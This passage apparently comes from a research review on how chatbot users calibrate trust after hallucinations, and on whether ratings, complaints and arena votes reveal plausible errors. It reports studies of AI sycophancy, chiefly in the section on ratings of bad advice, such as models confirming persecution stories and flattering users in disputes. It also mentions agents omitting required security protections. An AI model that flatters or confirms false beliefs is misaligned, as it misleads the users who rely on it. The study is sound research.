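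Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context instead of losing it altogether. Many respondents said they checked answers for university or work but not for everyday questions, and half said they verified some answers and not others. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% for information that had to be correct.

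This is a sensible way to decide what to check, but it isn't trust calibration in the strict sense, because a chatbot doesn't become more accurate when the answer matters less. The respondent was adjusting to how much an error would matter, which they could judge, rather than to how likely one was.

The answers also depend on what people had noticed. Another 14% were unsure whether they had ever seen a hallucination, and the 18% who said they had not may have failed to notice them. Someone with a well-founded opinion of the chatbot and someone who overlooked most of its mistakes could both report that their trust is unchanged.

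Some reports of behaviour were also unreliable. A few respondents said they always verified the output, then described using the chatbot's summaries uncritically. Others lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination, so their answers didn't reflect earlier experience. While 38% claimed to check everything, a 2025 industry survey that Ryser and colleagues cite found that only 27% of users in Germany regularly checked AI-generated content. Ryser and colleagues call for chat logs and studies that follow people over time.

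Even an honest and accurate report of trust may not predict behaviour. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people who knew their adviser had been wrong every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice in the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, people who got no feedback said the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but followed both equally. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore recommends measuring belief and reliance separately, because feedback may leave a belief unchanged, change it too little, or change it without affecting behaviour.

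A survey of trust cannot measure calibration by itself because, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out, a general rating leaves out what the system can do. Researchers would need to know how often the chatbot answered the questions of Ryser and colleagues' respondents incorrectly, and which answers the respondents used, to find out whether they had learned how far to trust it.

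### Which uses reveal errors?

In some tasks, users find out whether an AI's answer was right just by using it. If a chatbot writes a program with a missing bracket, the program won't run, and the user knows within seconds. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet may produce an error message, and a user given the wrong train time will soon discover the mistake at the station.

Survey evidence from programmers suggests that experience with AI affects how far they trust it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that only 29% of the developers surveyed trusted the accuracy of AI, down from 40% in earlier years, although 80% now used AI tools. Their most common frustration was code that was "almost right, but not quite". The decline in trust is consistent with people learning from failures, but publicity or a change in who was using the tools could also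 explain it.

Even running AI-written code exposes only some of its errors. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a classification of real problems in AI-written code, includes 87 syntax and type errors, many of which stop a program from running. It also includes faults that may not trigger an error message when the program runs. In 50 cases the code lacked some of the required functions, and in others it responded to the wrong event, such as the wrong user action.

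Programmers write tests to catch such mistakes, and *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows how many can go unnoticed without them. In the study, four models each made five attempts to fix each of 50 known bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the projects' tests. For 19 of the bugs, all five attempts failed, and the failed fixes were very similar, so asking again would probably not have exposed the mistake. The rates are out of date because better models are now available, but a fix that looks finished is still not evidence that the bug is gone.

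Tests can also miss errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 security failures in code written by AI agents. In 22 of them, the agent left out an entire protection that the task required. A program without that protection can work normally for years until somebody attacks it.

Health advice gives much weaker feedback. Most colds and sore backs get better whatever the patient does, which makes useless advice look effective. If a chatbot wrongly says a symptom is harmless, the consequences may take months to appear, and the patient may never connect them with the conversation. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about financial, dietary and career advice. Someone who fails to get a job after a chatbot has rewritten her application can't tell whether the chatbot, a stronger candidate or the employer's budget was to blame.

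Historical questions often have a documented answer, but a reader who believes the wrong date will find out only if she looks it up or repeats it to someone who knows better. Other questions, such as why a war began or whether to forgive a friend, may never have an answer that everyone accepts. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are poorly equipped to spot mistakes.

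Rejecting advice can also hide the outcome. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that turns down an applicant and so never sees how that student would have done. Similarly, a user who has become too suspicious of a chatbot may ignore a sound suggestion and never discover that it would have worked, whereas over-reliance sometimes leads to a visible failure.

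## Do visible failures create false confidence about subtle ones?

People who overlook plausible errors will overrate a chatbot even if it never makes a glaring one. Glaring errors may make this worse, because someone who keeps catching silly mistakes may become more confident in the answers that look fine. She may treat an answer with no visible flaw as if it had passed a check, or conclude from her catches that she is good at spotting every kind of error. She may also find one flaw in a long answer and stop looking for others.

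A silly mistake may instead make her suspicious of everything else the chatbot writes, so that she checks more and catches more errors. Psychologists have tested these ideas separately, mostly with news headlines, spreadsheets, medical images and automated machinery, and occasionally with AI.

### Taking an unmarked answer as checked

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false news stories. Inventing a story takes far less work than checking one, so most false stories never get a warning. A reader who sees a headline without a warning may think that nobody has checked it, or that somebody checked it and found it true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether warnings on some headlines make people believe the others more.

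They first show that even a perfectly rational reader would do this. Suppose that a reader gives a headline a probability *p* of being true before she looks for a warning, and that a false headline has a probability *c* of getting one. If true headlines never get a warning, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

probability that an unmarked headline is true = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

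If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers mark three-quarters of the false ones, an unmarked headline has an 80% chance of being true. Whenever fact-checkers catch any false headlines, the unmarked ones are more likely to be true than headlines in general. Pennycook and colleagues' full model, which allows for mistakes by the fact-checkers, leads to the same conclusion. But the false headlines that fact-checkers missed also gain credibility from being unmarked.

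In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw Facebook's warning on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the other group, false headlines with a warning averaged 0.187, and those without one averaged 0.229. True headlines rose by about as much as the false headlines without a warning, from 0.530 to 0.542.

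The gain for unmarked headlines was about a third the size of the loss for marked ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people didn't notice or understand the warning. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The effects were larger in a second study, where 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. A red "FALSE" stamp appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines, and participants were told that fact-checkers had examined 75% of all the headlines. Without stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The stamps still reduced the sharing of false news overall because they appeared on most of the false headlines. If both effects stayed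 the same size, stamping less than about a third of the false headlines would have increased it. But if stamps were rare, readers might infer less from a missing one.

A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, and the implied truth effect disappeared. This group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than the group that saw no stamps.

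The closest parallel with AI is a product that marks its own doubtful passages. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about separate parts of an answer, and warns that users may assume the unhighlighted parts have been checked. The danger is greatest when the model repeats a false claim every time, because the method leaves that claim unmarked. The warning is reasonable, but the paper does not measure how users respond.

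Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested highlights that mark suspect sentences in an AI's answers. Twelve people used the answers, some of which contained planted errors, to answer quiz questions about invented company documents. They could open the documents to check. They got 78.1% of the questions right without highlights, 84.4% with one colour for all suspect sentences, and 87.5% with separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims.

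However, GPT-5, which chose the sentences to highlight, flagged all 104 of the bad sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so people who trusted the unhighlighted text were right to do so. The experiment shows that an almost perfect detector helps, but not what happens when a detector misses errors. Accuracy was lower in a small follow-up with deliberately flipped labels, but wrong labels can mislead people by casting doubt on sound sentences as well as by leaving errors unmarked, so this result doesn't isolate the implied truth effect either.

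A study of labels on AI-generated images provides better evidence. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union social media posts that paired an image with a true or false claim. Some participants saw AI images labeled "AI-Generated", some saw labels that were occasionally wrong, and a control group saw no labels. The label indicates where an image came from, not whether the claim beside it is true, but participants treated it as a sign that the claim was false. Compared with the control group, participants who saw labels rejected more of the false claims beside AI images, but they also believed more of the false claims beside human-made images, most of which had no label.

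A chatbot that sometimes says "I don't know" also screens out some likely errors for the user. In the September results for AA-Omniscience, about 86% of Gemini 4 Argon's full answers were right, compared with 77% for GPT-6 Astra, which declined less often. Users have good reason to put more trust in answers from a model that often declines, but about one in seven of Argon's full answers was still wrong.

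The comparison with headlines is weaker for most chatbot answers, which carry no marks. The reader knows that nobody else has checked them for errors. A glaring error in one answer is also some evidence against the others, because they all come from the same system. Headlines come from many publishers, so a warning on one is little evidence about the next.

The Bayesian argument still applies if the reader checks the answers herself, with *c* as her catch rate. The user in the 100-answer example caught 5.8 of the 14 errors, or 41%. An answer that passes her check has a 91% chance of being right, so she should trust it somewhat more than the average answer. But if she believes she catches 95% of all errors, the formula gives 99%. Her confidence in answers that look fine therefore depends on how good she thinks she is at catching errors.

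### Confidence from catching errors

A spreadsheet with a wrong formula often looks like a correct one. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) reports that the more careful audits found errors in 91% of 54 real spreadsheets, yet people who build spreadsheets rarely test them afterwards. Panko suspected they were too confident to see the need.

Panko asked students on a business course to build a two-year income statement from a written description and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. The 35 students who worked alone gave an average estimate of 18%, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three did better, with an average estimate of 13% and errors in 27% of their spreadsheets. Panko later showed one class these results and asked the students who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought they were among the few who had got it right,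 and well over half did.

Catching errors may contribute to this confidence. Panko describes a ship simulator study in which skilled watch officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and grew more confident in their skill each time they avoided a collision. Similarly, someone who corrects a few formulas while building a spreadsheet may decide that she is good at finding mistakes and doesn't need to test the result.

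Panko's experiment shows that the students were overconfident, but not why. Students who had noticed no errors might have given the same low estimates. The students in the experiment were also judging their own work, and people may judge a machine's more harshly. The simulator study is closer to the hypothesis, but a chatbot user avoids only the errors she notices, unlike the officers, who had avoided every collision.

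The user in the 100-answer example could greatly underestimate how many errors she misses. She catches 95% of glaring errors. If she assumes she catches 95% of all errors, then after catching 5.8 she would infer that there were 6.1 in total and that she missed 0.3, when she actually missed 8.2. The table repeats the calculation for the update that removes the glaring errors.

| Per 100 answers | Before the update | After the update |
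|---|---|---|
| Errors she catches | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Errors she thinks she missed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Errors she missed | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Her catch rate for all errors | 41% | 20% |

Her real catch rate halves because the errors she was good at catching are gone. She underestimates the number she missed by 7.9 both times, so the glaring errors do not add to the underestimate. They matter because her 95% figure comes from them, and it is accurate for glaring errors but far too high for plausible ones. Without them, she would have less reason to think she catches almost every error.

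Her own checks could give her a better estimate. Suppose she found the two plausible errors by looking up a random fifth of the answers that seemed fine. The other four-fifths would then probably contain about eight more, which is close to the truth. To make this estimate, she has to count the answers she checked and record the errors she found by checking separately from those she noticed on reading.

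Talking with a chatbot can strengthen a user's impression of being in control. When a user points out an error, the chatbot often apologises, but Shoufan and Esmaeil note that the user can't tell whether it has solved the problem or only agreed. They also cite research in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall but only 44% in complex clinical cases, so success with simple errors seems to be a poor guide to performance on harder ones.

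People who use AI overestimate how well they have done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people solved logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about three points above the norm for the test but overestimated their scores by about four points. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves more than strong performers do when working without AI, but this difference shrank or vanished when people had AI.

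These results fit the idea that people overrate their ability to catch errors, but other explanations fit equally well. The participants may have trusted the model. They may also have become more confident because the model sounded confident. Koch describes another experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed. None of this work varied how many errors people caught before they rated themselves.

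Self-confidence doesn't always make people less careful, either. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who were more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating AI output, while those who trusted the AI more put in less. In an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little. A user who feels skilled at catching errors might therefore look harder for them, or reject more correct answers. There is some support for individual steps in the claim that catching errors makes people accept plausible ones, but nobody has shown that the full sequence occurs.

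### Stopping after the first flaw

Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. They called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that a doctor who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. In their review, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report that such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology. Students with no medical training also miss targets in this way when they search for letters on a screen.

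The review finds mixed evidence that people stop searching too soon. In an early test with chest X-rays, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, and in a later laboratory eye-tracking study, people kept searching after finding a first target. But people who searched for less time after finding the first target were more likely to miss a second.

People may also miss a second target because, after finding the first, they look for more of the same kind and overlook anything different. In simulated baggage searches, they missed fewer second items when the two were identical. Or the first target may occupy attention and memory that people need to find the second. Removing the first target from the screen once people had found it reduced the misses. Adamo and colleagues conclude that each explanation has some support but none accounts for all the results.

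Some of the reported misses may not exist. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that a common way of measuring the effect can find it when there is none. Its example is someone looking for scissors and tape in a cluttered drawer. Suppose she finds the scissors 65% of the time when there is no tape in the drawer, and the tape 90% of the time when there are no scissors. Suppose also that finding one has no effect on finding the other.

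In 100 drawers containing both items, she will find both in 58.5 on average and only the tape in 31.5. The common method counts only drawers where she found the tape first. If the scissors turn up first in a fifth of the drawers where she finds both, that leaves 46.8 drawers with both items found and 31.5 with only the tape found. She found the scissors in just under 60% of these, so finding the tape appears to have lowered her chance of finding the scissors by about five percentage points. But the method excludes the drawers where the scissors were easiest to find, while the comparison figure of 65% includes them.

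Becker and colleagues propose calculating the value the common measure would have if there were no real effect, then comparing the results with that value. When they did this for two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In a data set published by other researchers, the effect shrank but remained.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, used this correction in an experiment that varied how visible the targets were. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each experimental scene had three versions, one with an obvious face, one with a face that blended into the background, and one with both. Different participants saw different versions. The 60 participants had half an hour to search 60 scenes, each with up to two faces.

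Participants found 58.3% of the faint faces when they were shown alone and 48.1% of the same faces when an obvious one was also present. This comparison includes every scene with a faint face, so it avoids the bias that Becker and colleagues identified. The common measure was 46.2%, well below the 55.4% expected under their correction if there were no effect.

People also stopped searching sooner after finding an obvious face. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one and 16.5 seconds if the faint face was the only one in the scene. People who tended to search longer after finding an obvious face found more of the faint ones. Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment and found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone, compared with 50.0% of those that appeared with an obvious face. Their training evidently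 didn't prevent the effect, although the sample was too small to show how large the effect is among radiologists.

Stopping early was partly sensible in this experiment, because a faint face was less likely when a scene contained an obvious one. A third of the scenes with an obvious face also contained a faint one, compared with half of the scenes without an obvious face, though nobody told the participants these proportions. In AI-written text, an obvious error probably makes subtle ones more likely. A silly mistake in a report may mean that the model is unreliable on that subject, so the rest of the report deserves more checking.

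There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to text. A reader can discard a short answer with a glaring error, so the danger is in longer work that she repairs and keeps, such as a report, a contract or a program. She might correct a misspelled name in the minutes of a meeting and overlook the wrong date two lines further down. Most readers would still read to the end, so the equivalent of ending the search early would be reading the rest less critically. If people look for more of the same kind of error, as one theory holds, someone who discovers an invented citation may check the other citations but not the arithmetic.

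### Suspicion after a failure

Some research on automation supports the opposite hypothesis, that a failure makes people more careful. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to arrange the repair. The students could verify its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. They had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults themselves, and the researchers had told them always to check.

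At the end of the session, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Half of them had already seen it fail once, at the start. The table shows how many students in each group of 22 followed the final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. In the two groups that worked with the aid for longer, students who had seen it fail examined 97.4% of the readings they needed, while the others examined 92.0%. The students who had seen it fail slowly regained their trust over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before.

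Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that experiencing failures may effectively counter automation bias. But the numbers are small, and most of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the first failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students in one group and two in the other followed the wrong diagnosis. The protection may fade over time, or chance may explain the pattern.

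The early failure was also a plausible error rather than a glaring one. The students could recognise the wrong diagnosis only by comparing it with the readings, and anyone who accepted it learned of the mistake when the alarm stayed on after the repair. Discovering such an error teaches people that an answer can look right and be wrong, which a glaring error doesn't teach. The experiment therefore supports showing people plausible errors but provides little evidence about the effect of glaring ones.

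Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall afterwards what the readings had shown. Suspicion may make people look at the evidence, but it helps only if they also take in what the evidence shows.

The target-search experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson address the question more directly because the aid's failures were glaring. These failures made people disagree with the aid more often on difficult targets, as the suspicion hypothesis predicts, but people also performed worse.

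Other results suggest that suspicion of one claim doesn't always extend to others. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had resisted a chatbot's false claims were no more sceptical of its next one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that groups that saw AI labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the researchers had considered that labels might remind people to think harder about every post, labelled or not.

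### How to test the claim directly

No published experiment seems to have shown people glaring AI errors and then measured how well they catch new plausible ones. Anthis and colleagues came close by randomly assigning people to see an AI tool fail on easy or hard diagrams. But they measured how much people would pay to use the tool, and someone can bid low without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

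A direct test could begin by randomly dividing people into three groups. Everyone would read 20 answers from the same chatbot and judge whether each was right. One group would see four glaring errors, another four plausible errors, and the third no errors. After judging all 20, people in the first two groups would learn which four were wrong.

The researchers would have to pretest the errors on similar people. A glaring error should be one that nearly everyone rejects on reading it, and a plausible error should be one that people reject no more often than a correct answer. The errors should concern equally important facts, so that the groups differ in how visible the errors were and not in how much harm they could do. The list of errors could create an implied truth effect, because people might conclude that someone had verified the other 16 answers. To prevent this, the researchers could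 tell every group that they are reporting only some of their checks.

Everyone would then judge the same 30 new answers, ten of them with plausible errors and none with glaring ones. For each answer, participants would say whether it was right and how confident they were. They could look up the facts, but this would take a little time. They would not see their results until the end, as in Anthis and colleagues' experiment, so that they could not learn from them during the measurement. They would also estimate how many errors they had missed. The table shows which results, relative to the group that saw no errors, would distinguish the main possibilities.

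| Effect of seeing earlier errors | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Confidence in accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confidence | Lower | Lower or unchanged | Higher |
| General suspicion | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Better discrimination | Higher | Unchanged or lower | Closer to actual accuracy |

Seeing a glaring error could make people trust the chatbot less but trust their own ability to catch errors more, and the two effects might cancel out. The group that saw plausible errors helps separate these effects, because its members would also learn that the chatbot makes mistakes, but wouldn't get the impression that the mistakes are easy to spot. If people who saw glaring errors caught fewer of the new plausible errors than this group did, and also thought they had missed fewer, that would be evidence of false confidence. Comparing them with the group that saw no errors would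 show whether seeing glaring errors does harm overall.

The experiment would need about 250 people in each of two groups to detect a five-point difference in catch rates, if those rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The effect could easily be smaller, since Pennycook and colleagues' first study found a rise of only about one point on a 100-point scale.

Testing whether people stop after the first flaw would require a separate task with longer texts. Following Hollingworth and colleagues, researchers could write three versions of each text, one with a glaring error, one with a plausible error and one with both. They would then compare the share of all plausible errors that people found with and without a glaring error in the same text. If people also had to correct and submit each text, the experiment would cover the case in which a missed error does harm.

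## What can user feedback tell a developer about errors?

Unlike researchers who plant errors, a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know which answers are wrong and has to rely on users' reactions. Users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers, send a complaint, correct the chatbot in their next message, or leave.

An error shows up in user feedback only if the user notices it, blames the chatbot and reacts in a way the developer can record. Suppose a chatbot gives too high an oven temperature for a cake. The cook will notice that the cake has burned, but she may blame her oven. Even if she blames the chatbot, she has probably closed the conversation by then and may not reopen it.

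The table shows what the developer might see in each case.

| Kind of feedback | If the user notices the error | If she misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | Thumbs up, or no rating |
| Choice between two answers | A vote for the other answer | A vote for the wrong answer, if it reads better |
| Complaint | A report of the error | Nothing |
| Correction in conversation | "That's wrong", or the same request again | Thanks, or a new question |
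| Leaving | A cancelled subscription | Continued use |

Leaving a chat is the hardest of these signals to interpret, because people do it both when they are annoyed and when they have what they came for.

### Common errors, few complaints

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 contain glaring errors and 1,000 contain plausible ones. The number of reports about each kind is:

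reports = errors × share caught × share of caught errors reported

| | Glaring errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share caught | 95% | 5% |
| Share of caught errors reported | 10% | 2% |
| Reports | 9.5 | 1 |

The plausible errors are ten times as common but produce about a tenth of the complaints. The example assumes that people report a smaller share of the plausible errors they catch, because they tend to discover them later and somewhere else, as the cook did. But even if people reported 10% of the errors they caught of each kind, the plausible errors would produce only 5 reports.

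If an update then removed every glaring error but doubled the plausible ones, complaints would fall from 10.5 to 2 while wrong answers rose from 1,100 to 2,000. A developer who judged the update by complaints would mistake it for a large improvement.

Users also complain about correct answers. If they wrongly reject 1% of the 98,900 correct answers and report 2% of those, they will send about 20 mistaken complaints, almost twice the number of justified ones, for a total of about 30. If the plausible errors doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise to about 31. A developer would need tens of millions of answers from each version to distinguish that rise from chance. A large company has that many, but a change in who uses the chatbot or where the report button appears could easily have a bigger effect.

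### Reactions in real conversations

People often react to an answer in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the three researchers read 300 of these conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 conversations contained 101 pieces of feedback, spread over 77 of them.

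Users repeated or rephrased a request in 37 cases, and in 24 they asked for something the answer should have included. They told the model it was wrong in only 31 cases, and explained how in 18 of those. In the remaining 9 cases, they gave praise. Most of this feedback therefore shows a developer that the user was dissatisfied but doesn't identify a false statement.

The classification leaves out users who ignore an error and carry on, because recognising that reaction requires knowing where the errors are. Other researchers had already marked the errors in one older set of conversations, with a chatbot from 2019. A sample of 100 of these conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, so users let at least 37 errors pass without comment. Users may speak up more often now, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found more than twice as much negative feedback in the newer conversations.

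In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some of the conversations came from the same collection and the rest from WildChat, which recorded people using OpenAI's models for everyday tasks. Late in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Praise was rare and didn't always mean the answer was good. In the first collection, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying.

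Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from the negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write new answers to requests that had drawn a negative reaction, using either the request alone or the request, the first answer and the user's reaction. They then trained two small models on the new answers. Including the reaction raised scores in three of four comparisons on a test of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on a test with longer and more complex requests. One explanation they offer is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which can make it follow clear instructions less closely.

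Some of the noise came from how Liu and colleagues found feedback. They used GPT-4o-mini for this too, and in the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. About four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They had a model plant natural-sounding errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a comment about the error, and a judge model decided whether the error was gone. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

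| | Resolved without feedback (%) | Resolved with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86 | 96 |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43 | 78 |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70 | 89 |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26 | 53 |

When the judge model was asked only to pick the better of two revisions, it often missed the improvement. In the real conversations where only the revision with feedback addressed the complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An AI judge also scored the tests that Liu and colleagues used, so it may have missed some improvements there too. Developers who replace users with an AI judge may therefore miss plausible errors.

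The experiment shows how valuable feedback is once somebody has spotted the error. The model that planted the errors also wrote the comments on them, and few users would have caught a missing condition in a database command. For the real complaints, "resolved" means the revision did what the user asked, which makes an answer worse if the user was mistaken. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the judge model on these complaints.

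Many complaints aren't about errors. By the researchers' automated count, only 48% of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. When someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, she tells the chatbot something about herself, but the first recipe may have been good.

### Good ratings for bad advice

Users may give a high rating to an answer that misleads them. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of the company's chatbot, Claude, had rated with a thumbs up or down. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm an elaborate story of persecution, call a user's partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sends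 to a love interest.

Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The classifier also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs.

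Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. People who had sent a message that Claude drafted sometimes wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me", whereas most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. This fits the idea that users mark down only the harm they recognise. But the classifier relied on what users wrote, so the method itself produces part of the result. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" is expressing both belief and approval, and a user who expresses regret is more likely to give a thumbs down.

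The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. The most serious cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

The share of rated conversations with a potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility is that models made fewer basic mistakes, so users complained about those less often and other problems made up more of the feedback, even if they were no more common than before.

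In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of different answers in three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. They studied *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement or flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of this fault. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

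Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again, but they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Many described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A developer who compared the two chatbots by ratings or by how many users came back would have chosen the sycophantic one.

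The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. The sycophantic advice is also wrong only if one accepts the verdict of Reddit users, and the real conflicts had no verdict. Moral advice is an extreme case, because the user can rarely look up the right answer. A user who sees two conflicting answers to a factual question at least knows that one of them is wrong.

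### Do votes between two answers reward accuracy?

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects votes of this kind on a large scale. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that such rankings reward answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that those answers are correct.

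Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. Across 128,317 Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025, accuracy influenced votes more than any other feature. An AI judge scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, and a statistical model separated the effect of accuracy from those of length, formatting and the language model that wrote the answer.

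The table uses their estimates to show how often the average voter would choose a perfectly accurate answer over a less accurate one that is otherwise the same. If accuracy made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

| Accuracy score of the other answer | Perfect answer wins (%) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53 |
| 7 | 57 |
| 5 | 62 |
| 3 | 79 |
| 1 | 95 |

Voters severely punished gross inaccuracy but hardly distinguished a perfect answer from a slightly wrong one. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, so length mattered more than the difference between an accuracy score of 7 and a perfect 10. On prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, a perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 54% of the time.

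Voters catching glaring errors and missing plausible ones would explain this, but the score measures how inaccurate an answer is, not how visible its errors are. Voters may have noticed small errors and forgiven them. The AI judge's mistakes could also have made good answers harder to distinguish from nearly good ones. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second model score a sample, the two judges put about 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) but often disagreed about which answers belonged in the middle band.

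French voters seem to respond to style as well. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs. After allowing for differences between the models and for other features of style, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with a more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. These effects are modest, since 11% higher odds raise an even chance of winning to about 53%.

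Bold text raised a response's odds of winning a vote by 16% when people voted after one message, but by only 3% when they had sent more than one. They may have paid more attention to the content by then, though people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who vote at once.

A site can adjust its ranking for style by estimating how much length and formatting affect votes and subtracting that effect. Arena has shown an adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

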